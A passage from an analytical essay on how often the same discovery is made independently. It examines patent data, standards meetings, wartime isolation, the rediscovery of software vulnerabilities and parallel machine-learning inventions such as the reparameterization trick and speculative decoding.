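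Cotropia and Schwartz find that the patents examiners use in rejections tend to be more valuable by other measures, such as whether the owner pays to renew them. This fits the evidence from proteins that important problems attract more searchers, but there are other explanations. Valuable patents also tend to have more independent claims, each of which can block an application, and valuable products attract imitators. The link with litigation is less secure. The published study found one, but the 2018 draft did not, according to *judging patents by their rejection use* (2018), a blog post about the draft.

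### Inventors who could not have known

A change in American law helps show how many overlapping inventions came from people who were unaware of each other. Before 2000, the USPTO kept applications secret until it granted a patent, which could take years. Under the American Inventors Protection Act, it began publishing most applications 18 months after filing.

*Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) measured how often patent applications blocked later ones to test whether early disclosure prevented duplicate work. It found that duplication fell in both the American and European patent systems. Clancy puts the fall at 5 to 15%. *Patent Publication And Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) also concludes that publication reduces technological overlap.

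So at least some of the overlap had come from inventors who did not know about the earlier application. Clancy infers that secrecy did not cause the other 85 to 95% of the overlap. This goes too far, because the law still allowed 18 months of secrecy. Suppose that patents took three years to grant and that rival applications arrived evenly over that time. Half would arrive before publication, so a 10% fall overall would mean that publication had prevented 20% of those that would have come after it. Inventors already at work also need time to notice a publication, and some never search the patent records. The 5 to 15% is therefore better read as a minimum for the share of duplicates that came from inventors who did not know about the earlier application.

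### Learning from the same people

Inventors who don't know of each other's work may still have heard the same information. Ganguli and colleagues compared each pair of rivals in a patent interference with control pairs, made by replacing one rival with the inventor of another patent in the same technology from about the same date. The real rivals were 1.4 to 4.0 times as likely as the control pairs to live in the same local area. They also lived closer together than inventors linked by a patent citation. Ganguli and colleagues conclude that the rivals shared knowledge that people pass on in person and seldom write down. Part of the clustering could have other causes, such as firms that need the same specialised workers settling in the same places and working on the same problems.

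One of the disputes shows how knowledge can spread locally. Two parties in Irvine, California, found that an electrical discharge helps to attach the side struts that hold an artificial lens in the eye. A team at the drug company Allergan had the idea in 1985 and got it to work in December 1987. Larry Blake, who owned a small company, had the idea and got it to work in August 1987. The judges awarded Blake priority because the Allergan team had not shown that it was working steadily on the idea just before August.

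Blake had been a consultant at Allergan from June 1986 to April 1987. He worked on something else, but Allergan employees testified that the research department had no secrets and that anyone could walk in and out of the building. The official record counts this as two inventions. But if Blake picked up the idea at Allergan, he would not have come up with it without the Allergan team.

Mobile phone standards provide a more systematic record of what inventors shared. Companies develop these standards through a consortium called 3GPP, which publishes its meeting documents and attendance lists. Firms try to patent nearly everything they contribute, because they can charge for the use of any patent that the standard requires. *The determinants of parallel invention*, a draft by Kang and Bekkers (2022), covers 77 meetings of the group responsible for basic radio technology between 1999 and 2010.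 The meetings had 939 participants from 53 firms.

Kang and Bekkers compared pairs of patent applications. They treated a pair as having common exposure if the applicants filed after the same meeting, because all participating firms received the same documents. They treated the inventors as having interacted if the inventors had also attended that meeting in person. A language model scored the similarity of the patent claims from 0 to 1. They also checked whether an examiner had used one application against the other for lack of novelty or obviousness, using USPTO's *Office Action Research Dataset for Patents*, which covers 4.4 million written decisions that examiners sent to applicants between 2008 and mid-2017.

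Examiners found a conflict in about 1 in 10,000 of the 12.9 million pairs. The draft's averages and correlations imply that conflicts were about 1.7 times as common among pairs with common exposure as among other pairs, and about 4.5 times as common when the inventors had attended the same meeting. These ratios do not adjust for other differences between the patents, but the larger one is close to the factor of about five in the draft's summary.

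The summary also reports a 2.3-percentage-point rise in the likelihood of similar inventions, but this figure comes from the language model's score, which is not a probability. The average score was 0.61, and attending the same meeting raised it by about 0.02, or roughly a fifth of the usual variation between pairs. Common exposure raised it by 0.003 at most. In the published version of *The determinants of parallel invention*, Kang, Bekkers and Ohyama (2024) again found both effects and described the effect of personal interaction as stronger and more robust.

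The meetings may not have caused all of this. Firms presumably send engineers who already work on the topics under discussion, so attendance also shows who was close to the problem beforehand. The measure of common exposure is even weaker evidence, because it includes every pair whose applicants filed in the same two-month gap between meetings, and any passing industry trend would have a similar effect.

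If even part of the effect is real, estimates of the number of searchers based on a count of duplicates can be badly wrong. Suppose a group of engineers starts to hold such meetings and its duplicate pairs become 4.5 times as common. The number of possible pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of people, so an observer who attributed the increase to group size would conclude that the group had more than doubled, although nobody had joined.

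These engineers may still be close to each other's ideas, and any of them might be able to replace another, depending on where their shared information came from. If it came from a standards document, the others would have had it without the first inventor. If it came from the first inventor, as it may have in the lens case, the discovery was little more secure with two finders than with one.

### When communication stopped

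Wars and political divisions have reduced contact between whole communities of scientists. Clancy describes a study of the First World War by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018). Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and conferences with speakers from both sides mostly stopped. The share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%.

Iaria and colleagues translated the titles of scientific papers into English and used a statistical method to judge when different words belonged to the same topic. They compared each title with the five most similar ones from its own country, from allied countries and from the enemy side. Before the First World War, a paper's closest matches from the future enemy were about as similar to it as those from its own country. From 1914, the enemy titles became less similar each year until the war ended. The gap then stopped growing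 but did not fully close.

Both sides started the war with much the same literature. If the state of knowledge had determined what scientists did next, their work should have stayed similar for some time. Instead it diverged quickly, which suggests they had been working on similar things partly because they read each other's papers and met at conferences. Wartime needs may also have contributed to the divergence, and that effect would have occurred even if the journals had arrived on time.

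Titles show what scientists were working on, but not whether they found the same results. Communication can increase duplication by drawing more people to an open problem, as the standards meetings seem to have done, or reduce it by letting people stop once they learn of a solution, as the early publication of patent applications did. The war interfered with news of both problems and solutions. Fewer scientists on opposite sides chose the same topics, but those who did may have duplicated each other's results more often than before.

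Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012), cited by Clancy, describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of mathematicians in Moscow over four decades. One of its members, Vladimir Arnold, solved a famous problem of David Hilbert's and founded a new field of geometry. Americans did much less in these areas than the size of their mathematical community would suggest. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that people there had done a lot of work on such problems.

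These cases are evidence against the strong version of inevitability, in which a discovery soon appears wherever people have the necessary knowledge. They are weaker evidence of how often people fail to solve a problem they are working on, because the two communities had chosen different problems. Kolmogorov's influence on that choice also complicates Merton's comparison of a genius with many lesser scientists. Others might have been able to prove his theorems, but few of them would have been working in the area without someone like him.

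The isolation may also have harmed research less than the stories suggest. American mathematicians cited Soviet papers much more after contact resumed, but the total number of papers and the citations they received changed little. Clancy suggests that Americans may already have learned of the most important Soviet ideas or found them independently.

The existence of unknown results does not show how likely rediscovery was. Suppose Soviet and American mathematicians had no contact for 40 years, the Soviets made discoveries at a steady rate, and the Americans had a 2.5% chance per year of finding each one. About 63% of the Soviet discoveries would still be unknown in America at the end. If the chance were 10%, about 23% would be unknown, mostly from the last decade. Diaconis's experience is compatible with either rate.

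Clancy proposes a better test, which is to count how many of the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West had an American counterpart. Under the same assumptions, there should be about 37 if the yearly chance was 2.5% and 77 if it was 10%. For the papers without a counterpart, historians would also have to find out whether Americans had tried and failed or had never worked on the problem.

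## Rediscovery of software vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider misuse the computer running it. Counting these flaws avoids several problems with counting inventions. An expert can check two reports against the code and judge whether they describe the same flaw. Finders often keep a flaw secret until the software's maker has released a fix, or patch, so others can still find it independently. Makers also tend to log the date of each report.

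The best-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers steal a website's private keys. OpenSSL is an encryption library that supported as much as two-thirds of web traffic in 2014. Nobody reported the flaw for years, and then Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other.

If people studying OpenSSL had a constant chance of finding Heartbleed and would have taken two years on average, the chance of a second find within five days of the first would be only about 0.7%. Something may therefore have drawn both finders to the same code that spring. But among 1,000 serious flaws we would expect about seven coincidences this close, and people remember the most dangerous ones. So Heartbleed is weak evidence that many people were close to finding it.

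Finders can mistake one flaw for several, even with the code at hand. In the private stock of exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied, one analyst had written three exploits for what turned out to be a single flaw. The group that owned the exploits learned this only when someone else published a description of the flaw.

Governments that keep flaws secret for spying or police work care about the rediscovery rate because criminals or rival states that find the same flaws can use them against the public.

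### Credits in Microsoft's bulletins

Microsoft's security bulletins often credit the people who reported the flaws being patched. Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), used these credits to measure rediscovery among the 288 flaws in the bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited nobody for 106 of them, presumably because its own staff had found them or someone had made them public without warning. Of the other 182 flaws, 12 had two independent finders and 2 had three, giving a rediscovery rate of 7.7%.

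Two names in a bulletin can also mean that two people worked together, so Ozment read the finders' published reports and emailed some of the finders. He counted a pair as independent only if at least one of them said so, and a group of three only if two of them did.

Some of the finds were close together. Two people reported the same flaw on 14 and 23 March 2003, and three people reported another on 6 May, 20 June and 7 July 2004. But Microsoft first heard about one flaw around April 2002 and still had not released a patch when the second report arrived in August 2004.

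That second report would not have counted if Microsoft had patched the flaw promptly. Ozment thought that patches usually took less than three months, but 8 of the 14 rediscovered flaws took 91 days or more to patch, and the average was about 200 days. Slow patches give other finders more time, so slowly patched flaws are probably over-represented among the 14. A rediscovery rate of 7.7% implies an expected lead of about three years if the usual window was three months, or about seven years if it was 200 days.

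### Duplicates with only one finder

Herr and colleagues used a much larger sample of 2,679 flaws from four software projects. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones. Of these, 340 (12.7%) had more than one finder. The rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL, compared with 10.8 to 21.9% for the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android operating system.

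These are revised figures, published in October 2017. The July version covered more than 4,300 flaws and gave a rate of 15 to 20% within a year, according to a post by the data company Risk Based Security. Herr and colleagues had relied on a label in Chrome's public database that marks reports as duplicates. But many of those duplicates came from ClusterFuzz, a Google system that can file its own reports after feeding a program junk data until it crashes. Others came from one person reporting the same flaw several times.

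In the revision, they checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and counted a flaw as rediscovered only if different parties had reported it. They also limited the Chrome sample to flaws in the version released to the general public. The rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

The mistake was counting reports instead of finders. If 1,000 flaws each have one human finder, and a machine reports 100 of them twice, the database contains 100 duplicates even though no additional people were near any of the flaws. Counting names can also count the same person twice. Risk Based Security found the same researcher listed twice for one Microsoft flaw, apparently because he had submitted it through two companies that pay for such reports.

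Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when both the automated tool ClusterFuzz and an outsider had found it. That is reasonable for judging danger, since an attacker could run a similar tool. It is less useful for estimating how many researchers are near the same idea, because discoveries by people who run the same program or ask the same AI system are not fully independent.

Other errors make the measured rediscovery rate too low. In a comment on one Chrome flaw, a member of Google's security team wrote that Google had also found it internally. The flaw was counted as rediscovered only because another outsider had reported it, so comments on other flaws may mention rediscoveries that were not counted. OpenSSL's records joined two names with "&" if they had found a flaw separately and with "and" if they had worked together. But OpenSSL credited only Mehta for Heartbleed, so anyone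 relying on its records would have counted the most famous rediscovery in the field as a flaw found only once.

In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscovered flaws were reported a second time within about a month of the first report. For Chrome, the second report came more than six months after the first for only 10 of the 195 rediscovered flaws. Some quick duplicates may have a common cause, because Chrome's public records can alert people to places where similar flaws might be.

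The timing for Android is less precise because Google supplied only the month of each report. Of the 77 rediscovered flaws, 20 had their second report in the same calendar month as the first. Another 29 had it in the following month, which brings the total to 49, or 64%, but reports in adjacent months can be almost two months apart. Those 49 were 13.9% of all Android flaws in the study, the share that its original version described as rediscovered within 60 days.

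### A private stock of exploits

Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that their finders had not reported to the software's maker. A private group that RAND calls BUSBY gave them information on 207 exploits collected between 2002 and 2016. BUSBY's researchers had found nearly all the flaws. The group withheld another 20 to 30 exploits because they were too sensitive.

About 40% of the flaws had become public by the end of the study. The median share that became public in a year was 5.76%, calculated as if the owner checked the stock once a year and discarded any flaws that had become public.

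That median yearly share would give the exploits an average life of about 17 years, far longer than the 6.9 years from the survival analysis. Part of the gap arises because the median doesn't reflect how high the share was in the worst years. The yearly shares had a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, which is larger than the median, so a few years with high shares probably raised the mean well above the median.

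The yearly shares also cover 192 exploits, while the estimate of average life covers 127. The larger group includes flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code and flaws whose status was unclear. An average life of 6.9 years implies that 13.5% of the 127 become public in a year. If none of the other 65 do, the share for all 192 is 8.9%.

New exploits lower the yearly share further. An exploit added to the stock in October has only three months to become public before a check at the end of December, yet it counts the same as one held all year. The survival analysis avoids this problem because it follows each exploit from its own date of discovery, but it relies on a model to estimate how much longer exploits that were still secret when the study ended would stay secret.

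In RAND's results, the share of flaws found by others ranges from under 1% to 40%, depending on the time allowed. Risk Based Security doubted the results because of this range, but that is a weak objection because more flaws should become public over longer periods. With an average life of 6.9 years, we would expect 3.5% to be public after 90 days and 87% after 14 years. The actual 14-year figure is 40%, largely because BUSBY found most of the flaws well after 2002, so they had less time to become public.

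The company's stronger objection was that a proper analysis needs the date when the other researcher found the flaw. RAND had the date of public disclosure, which may be months later. In Ozment's 14 cases, an average of about 200 days passed between the first report and the patch. If the delay was similar here, the average time to rediscovery would be closer to six and a half years than 6.9. Finders who never disclose a flaw could have a much larger effect on the estimate.

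Risk Based Security also complained, as did Herr and colleagues, that nobody outside the project could check the data. The company seems to have misunderstood the data. It suggested that defenders had collected the exploits from attacks on their own network, but BUSBY's researchers had written them. Because the data are secret, it is hard to tell whether the software flaws in BUSBY's data resemble those of other groups, which matters more than the size of the sample.

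Risk Based Security published its own list of Microsoft flaws and their credited finders to show how much the choice of data can affect the result. It found a sharp rise in rediscovery in 2014, including one flaw with nine finders. The company called the list a draft and noted that Microsoft had changed how it credits people, so part of the variation between years may reflect how the records were kept.

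### Why the rates differ

Herr and colleagues disputed RAND's conclusion that rediscovery is rare, especially its median estimate of 0.87% within 90 days. They had found that someone else found 9.5% of serious Chrome flaws and 20.2% of serious Android flaws within three months, about 11 and 23 times RAND's estimate.

Most of this gap comes from the choice of the median. The average life of an exploit implies a 90-day rate of 3.5%, and the Chrome rate is about 2.7 times as high as that and the Android rate about 5.8 times. The remaining difference still matters in practice. Of the 287 high- or critical-severity Android flaws Google recorded in 2016, about 17 would have had another finder at a rate of 6%, compared with 63 at a rate of 21.9%.

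The next table compares the studies. Its last column converts each share into the average number of further finders per flaw in the time allowed, assuming all flaws in the sample are equally easy to find.

| Evidence | Time allowed for another find | Share found again | Further finders per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft bulletins | until the patch, usually under three months | 7.7% | 0.08 |
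| Chrome | mostly until the patch | 10.8% | 0.11 |
| Firefox | mostly until the patch | 14.0% | 0.15 |
| Android | mostly until the patch | 21.9% | 0.25 |
| OpenSSL | until the patch, sometimes only a week | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| RAND stock, from the average life | one year | 13.5% | 0.14 |

The RAND figure covers a full year, while most of the others cover shorter periods, so the real difference in hazard is larger than the last column suggests. Herr and colleagues also describe their rates as yearly, but a flaw patched after a month was unlikely to be recorded as rediscovered in the other eleven months. Their figures would probably be higher if every flaw had stayed unpatched for a year.

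The two studies also count different people as finders. Herr and colleagues include the software maker's own staff and anyone who reported the flaw to the maker. Ablon and Bogart include only outsiders whose discovery became public. Many companies pay for reports, which draws more people to look for flaws in their products and gives them a reason to report what they find.

The flaws are different too. BUSBY needed flaws that it could turn into reliable exploits and that would stay secret long enough to be useful. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different flaws than public researchers do, and use different techniques. People reading the code by hand can find deeper flaws than automated tools, which mostly find shallow ones.

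The nine exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders offer some support for this explanation. Programmers removed the flaws behind two by rewriting the code, and the other seven became public after an average of about 1.4 years. That average is not directly comparable with 6.9 years, because it leaves out the two that never became public. But seven of nine is a larger share than in the whole stock, where only about half of the exploits with a settled fate had become public. Flaws that outsiders sell may be easier for others to find, or the sellers may have told other people about them.

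Rediscovery rates also vary with severity. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had been found more than once, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two categories. Less severe flaws may be easier to find. The high and critical flaws in the Chrome and Android samples are probably harder to find than the average flaw, but many would still not have met BUSBY's standard.

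None of these studies can count finders who use a flaw in secret. If two-thirds of the people who find a Chrome flaw never report it, the number of further finders would rise from 0.11 to about 0.34 per flaw, and about 29% of flaws would have at least one. There is little direct evidence on the true proportion. A leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency included five serious flaws, and someone else had already found and used one of them. A sample of five is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 70%, and Herr and colleagues advise against relying on it.

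### Finders and failed searchers

Many people may be searching for flaws even when each flaw has few further finders. The experts whom Ablon and Bogart consulted estimated that there are between 300 and 3,000 highly skilled researchers worldwide. Less skilled researchers, who find flaws but do not turn them into working exploits, are at least ten times as numerous. If 1,000 equally able people had been searching Chrome, 0.11 further finders per flaw would mean that each person had about a 0.01% chance of finding a given flaw before the patch.

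Vulnerability researchers differ greatly in ability. Bugcrowd had more than 26,000 registered researchers, but ten of them had earned 23% of all the money it paid out. Of the 21 researchers listed for BUSBY, three accounted for 92 of the 204 exploits, while six had only one each, although part of this difference comes from how long people worked for BUSBY and how much of their work the group withheld. A count of everyone who searches would therefore overstate how many people are likely to find a difficult flaw.

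Hacking contests come closer to showing how many searchers there were. At Pwn2Own, contestants attack specified products for prizes, and the organisers record a collision when a contestant's flaw is already known to the maker or to an earlier contestant. Suppose that ten teams each bring one flaw in the same browser and that two of the ten flaws match. Ten teams make 45 possible pairs, so one match suggests a pool of about 45 flaws good enough for the contest. As with capture and recapture, this assumes that all those flaws are equally easy to find. The entry list also leaves out teams that searched and found nothing.

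### Few flaws or many?

The rates are also relevant to a long dispute about how many flaws software contains. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that a product has so many that people barely reduce the total during its lifetime, and that attackers are therefore unlikely to find the same ones as well-meaning researchers. Ozment used his 7.7% rate to reject the claim that rediscovery is rare enough to ignore. He was right, but the rate doesn't show that flaws are scarce, because people can keep finding the same few easy flaws among many hard ones.

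Ozment lists several reasons why different people might find the same flaw. They may use similar tools, or only a small part of a program may matter for security. They may also be responding to the same news, because when researchers discover a new type of flaw, others look for it in whatever products interest them. For example, people published 22 flaws in image-processing libraries between August and October 2004. Ablon and Bogart give a later example. After learning that the Stuxnet computer worm had used flaws in font handling, many researchers looked for more and found nearly all of them.

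Following one version of a program over time is a more direct test of scarcity. Ozment traced flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, to the dates when developers wrote the faulty code. He found that version 2.2, released in December 1997, already contained 39 of the flaws discovered over the next 30 months. Two statistical models fitted the pace of discovery. One estimated that about 4 flaws remained, and the other about 11.

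That would make flaws few enough to run out, but the evidence is weaker than the estimates suggest. Ozment accepted that models without depletion might fit the data equally well. He also had no measure of how many people were searching, so discoveries could have slowed because people lost interest. His later study with Stuart Schechter, which had more data, found that depletion began later and was slower than the depletion models had predicted, although the rate of new reports still fell.

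Experts have continued to disagree about how common flaws are. Ablon and Bogart report that in 2014 Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the study with the higher rediscovery rates, believed flaws were plentiful. The security expert Dan Geer thought they were scarce enough for the US government to buy up the market. Ablon and Bogart point out that a small overlap could mean that flaws are numerous, hard to find, or both.

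The study's data suggest that many flaws go undiscovered for years. When the study ended, BUSBY had 79 exploits for flaws that apparently nobody else had made public, including 13 in products no longer maintained by their makers. Another group with a similar stock would add to this number unless it held the same flaws. But others may have secretly found some of these flaws, which were spread across many products, so a single program could still have few exploitable flaws left.

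In the sample of Herr and colleagues, 87% of the flaws had no duplicate reports, but one had 11. If every flaw had the same expected number of further finders, the chance of any flaw in the sample having 11 would be less than one in a trillion. Some of those reports may have prompted others, but the difference is too large to explain unless a few flaws are far easier to find than the rest. Most plausibly, there are many serious flaws, and most have no other finder in the months before a patch, while a small minority have several. Someone who finds a flaw with a standard tool should therefore expect others to find it much sooner than the average rate implies.

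## Simultaneous discoveries among AI researchers

AI researchers read the same preprints and build on the same software libraries, so duplicate discoveries should be fairly common, and this shared exposure should explain many of them. These cases are also easier to check than most of those on the historical lists, because researchers usually post a dated paper online before a conference accepts it and often say in the paper who else had the idea.

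### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learns to generate new examples, such as images of handwritten digits, from a few hidden random numbers. One network turns the hidden numbers into an image. The other, the recognition model, takes an image and estimates which hidden numbers could have produced it. Both learn by gradient descent, in which a program calculates how a small change to each setting would affect the error, then adjusts the settings to reduce it.

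The random draw in the middle is an obstacle. If a hidden number z simply comes out of a random number generator, there is no obvious way to calculate how a change in the recognition model would have changed it. The solution is to separate the randomness from the settings. Instead of drawing z from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, the program draws a standard random number ε and calculates

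z = μ + σε

Raising μ by 0.1 now raises z by 0.1, and raising σ by 0.1 changes z by 0.1 × ε, so the program can calculate gradients through the random step. Researchers call this the reparameterization trick.

Kingma and Welling, in Amsterdam, published the method in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* in December 2013. In January 2014, Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, at Google DeepMind in London, published the same kind of two-network model in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, with the same formula written for several hidden numbers at once. Kingma and Welling wrote that the London team's work "was developed independently of ours", and Rezende and colleagues wrote that the two approaches "were developed simultaneously". Kingma and Welling must have added their remark in a revision, because their first version came out before the other paper.

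The two teams reached the formula by different routes, which supports their claim of independence. Kingma and Welling presented it as a general method for many kinds of random variable and used a single layer of hidden variables. Rezende and colleagues wanted several layers. They started from two mathematical identities, published by Price in 1958 and Bonnet in 1964, and offered the formula as an alternative to one of them that needed less computation. The formula counts as a doublet, though one could argue that the complete models are two singletons.

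The grade could also be higher than two. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) credits the trick to three independent teams, the third being Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla (2014). Kingma and Welling note that Salimans and Knowles had used a similar reparameterization in 2013.

Both original teams drew on the wake-sleep algorithm, an earlier method that also trains a recognition model, and on work from 2013 that made this kind of statistical inference practical for large datasets. Kingma and Welling also discuss a 2013 model called DARN, which had a similar structure but worked only with binary hidden variables. Daan Wierstra, a member of the London team, was one of DARN's five inventors. The London group's published work may therefore have helped draw the Amsterdam team to the same area, although neither team copied the other's solution.

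The timing suggests that something had recently made the idea easier to find. According to Rezende and colleagues, few people used the old identities, although Opper and Archambeau had applied them to a related statistical problem in 2009 and Graves had applied them to large neural networks in 2011. The identities had seen little use for about half a century before at least three teams arrived at the idea within roughly a year. As with the two proofs of the prime number theorem, this would be very unlikely if the yearly chance of discovery had been constant over the whole period. The most plausible causes are growing interest in neural networks and the new methods for large datasets.

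### Gumbel-softmax and the Concrete distribution

The reparameterization trick does not work directly for discrete choices. Suppose a hidden variable records which of ten digits an image shows. A small change to the network's settings either leaves the digit unchanged or switches it to another, so gradient descent has no gradual effect to follow.

In November 2016, two teams published the same way around this. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, gave it one name, and Maddison and colleagues called it the Concrete distribution. Both teams started from the Gumbel-Max trick, a known method for making random choices. To choose option i with probability π_i, a program takes the logarithm of each option's probability, adds a random number g_i from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and picks the option with the largest total. Both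 teams replaced the last step with a softmax, which gives every option a share:

y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the shares come to a definite choice. If three options have totals of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the first option gets more than 99.99%. The shares change smoothly with the settings, so gradient descent can use them.

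Few pairs on the historical lists match this closely. The two formulas differ only in the letters they use, as do the formulas the teams derived for the probability of each set of shares.

The teams used the formula differently in training. Maddison and colleagues rewrote the training objective for smooth shares so that it remained a lower bound on the quantity they wanted to maximise. Jang and colleagues put the smooth shares into the objective for definite choices. The result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, but they found that it worked well if they lowered the temperature gradually. They also proposed a version that makes a definite choice when the network runs and uses the smooth shares only to calculate gradients. Someone counting training methods instead of formulas would therefore count two related inventions.

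Jang and colleagues say that the other team discovered the distribution independently, and Maddison and colleagues describe the work as concurrent. But the teams already had connections. Jang and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Maddison and two others as a source for the Gumbel-Max trick. Shixiang Gu, from one team, and Andriy Mnih, from the other, had co-written a paper on calculating gradients through random steps that appeared at a conference earlier in 2016. The teams were based at Google Brain and DeepMind, separate laboratories with the same parent company.

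None of this is evidence of copying. But if earlier joint work led both teams to the problem, the match is weaker evidence of how many unconnected researchers could have found the formula.

Both papers also cite researchers who had similar ideas. Kočiský and colleagues had put noise through a softmax the same year, but drew it from a bell curve. Rolfe had proposed another smooth substitute for binary choices. So at least four teams were working on such substitutes in 2016, and two of them found the same one. The mathematics may have narrowed the options. Maddison and colleagues note that Gumbel noise, unlike bell-curve noise, gives a simple formula for the probability of each choice.

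Publication dates can make discoveries look closer together than they were. Both papers went to ICLR, a large machine learning conference whose deadline that year was in early November. If one team had the idea in May and the other in September, their papers could have come out in the same week because they shared a deadline.

### Four later cases

Three papers in September and October 2022 described what is now called flow matching. This method trains a network to move points of random noise step by step until they form an image. During training, the program mixes an image with noise in changing proportions,

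x_t = α_t × image + σ_t × noise

and the network learns which direction the mixture is moving in at each time t. Liu and Gong (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, called the method rectified flow. *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants* (2022) and *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022) introduced the other two versions.

*Text-to-Image Rectified Flow as Plug-and-Play Priors* (2024) describes the three as concurrent and explains that one difference between flow matching and rectified flow is that time runs the other way. *Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (2023) shows that those two methods are equivalent when they start from standard noise and rectified flow stops after its first round. Liu and Gong also repeated the procedure to straighten the paths, which lets a program generate an image in fewer steps. *Stochastic Interpolants* (2023) later treated this straightening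 as a possible addition to its own framework.

The grade of flow matching again depends on how the method is defined. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) traces it back to attempts in 2021 and 2022 to train similar models without simulating the whole path, and names six papers from 2022 and 2023 as forms of the modern method. If a strict definition requires repeated straightening, only rectified flow qualifies, and the discovery is a singleton. Under the guide's broad definition, the grade is up to six.

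Speculative decoding speeds up language models. A model normally produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a complete run of the model. In speculative decoding, a smaller, faster model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one run. A rule for accepting and rejecting guesses keeps the output probabilities the same as if the large model had worked alone. At the end of November 2022, *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias) reported that this made Google's T5-XXL model two to three times as fast. At the start of February 2023, *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues) reported a speed-up of 2 to 2.5 times on DeepMind's Chinchilla model.

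The two methods match closely, but two months would have been long enough for the second team to read the first paper and test the idea, so the dates fit either independent discovery or influence. The teams also worked for the same parent company, as in the Gumbel-softmax case, although each had its own large model and its own reason to make it faster.

Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, twice made similar discoveries at about the same time in early 2025. In January, they published reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. OpenAI had announced four months earlier that its o1 model had improved in this way, but had kept most of the details secret. Its competitors then knew that the approach worked, which makes a method much easier to find even when nobody explains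 it.

In February, both companies published forms of sparse attention, which saves computation by letting a language model consult only part of a long text at each step. DeepSeek's method, in *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), combines compressed versions of groups of tokens with a selection of individual parts of the text. *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* (Xiao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes Moonshot's method as dividing the text into blocks and sending each query to a few of them. Both methods fit the description "learning which parts of a long text to consult", so they count as the same invention unless the description also includes how the model makes the selection. The broad idea was about five years old by then. *Accelerating Mixture of Block Attention via Dynamic Routing* (2026) cites two earlier methods, Longformer and routing transformers, alongside DeepSeek's and Moonshot's.

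It also cites a series of newer variants, such as HySparse, PIVOT and BLASST. The number of variants suggests that sparse attention was a crowded area by 2026. But researchers who started after February 2025 could read both papers, so their work shows how many people were interested in the problem, not how many would have had the original idea.

Chance could explain why the same two companies coincided twice. Outsiders can notice a duplicate only if both laboratories publish their methods. If only four of ten laboratories did, there would be six possible pairs. If all pairs were equally likely to coincide, the chance that a second coincidence would involve the same pair as the first would be about 17%. If all ten published, there would be 45 pairs and the chance would be about 2%. People are also more likely to remember a second coincidence between the same two companies than one between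 two others.

| Idea | Time between papers | What the teams had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | about a month | earlier methods; one team cited a model from the other's group |
| Gumbel-softmax | less than a month | a joint paper by members of both teams; the same parent company |
| Flow matching | about a month for three papers | earlier attempts to avoid simulation |
| Speculative decoding | about two months | the same parent company |
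| Reasoning through reinforcement learning | less than a month | OpenAI's announcement of o1 |
| Sparse attention | less than a month | earlier sparse-attention methods |

### What it would take to measure a rate

These six cases are another list without a count of all discoveries, so they cannot give a rate of duplication. All six are also well known, so they probably overstate how often duplication happens in the field as a whole.

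The studies that produced rates for protein structures, patents and software flaws did not cover machine learning. A comparable study could start with a random sample of submissions to one conference, such as ICLR, which makes submissions public even when it rejects them. The sample would then include teams that lost a race and never published elsewhere. For each submission, researchers would look for other papers with the same main result that appeared within six months before or after it. They would need to record separately whether two papers shared a problem, a method or an exact formula, since the cases above show how much the grade depends on this.

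A sample of 1,000 submissions would be large enough to estimate the duplication rate usefully. If 3% had a duplicate, the study would find about 30, and the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way. Measuring how the rate varies between topics would take a far larger sample.

Searching papers for phrases such as "concurrent work" would be quicker, but authors also use the phrase for papers that only share a topic, and some don't mention rival work at all. Comparing the results of two detection methods would help estimate how many duplicates both missed. Suppose authors' own remarks reveal 40 duplicates, a comparison of the texts reveals 30, and 20 appear in both sets. The capture-recapture formula gives a total of 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. The true total would probably be higher, because both methods find the obvious duplicates most easily.

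The researchers could not tell from publication dates alone which duplicates were independent. They would also have to ask teams when they started, whom they had talked to and, ideally, when they first ran the successful experiment. Most machine learning teams keep dated records of their code and experiments, so these dates should be easier to recover than they were for the inventors of the telephone.

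### Rules for concurrent papers

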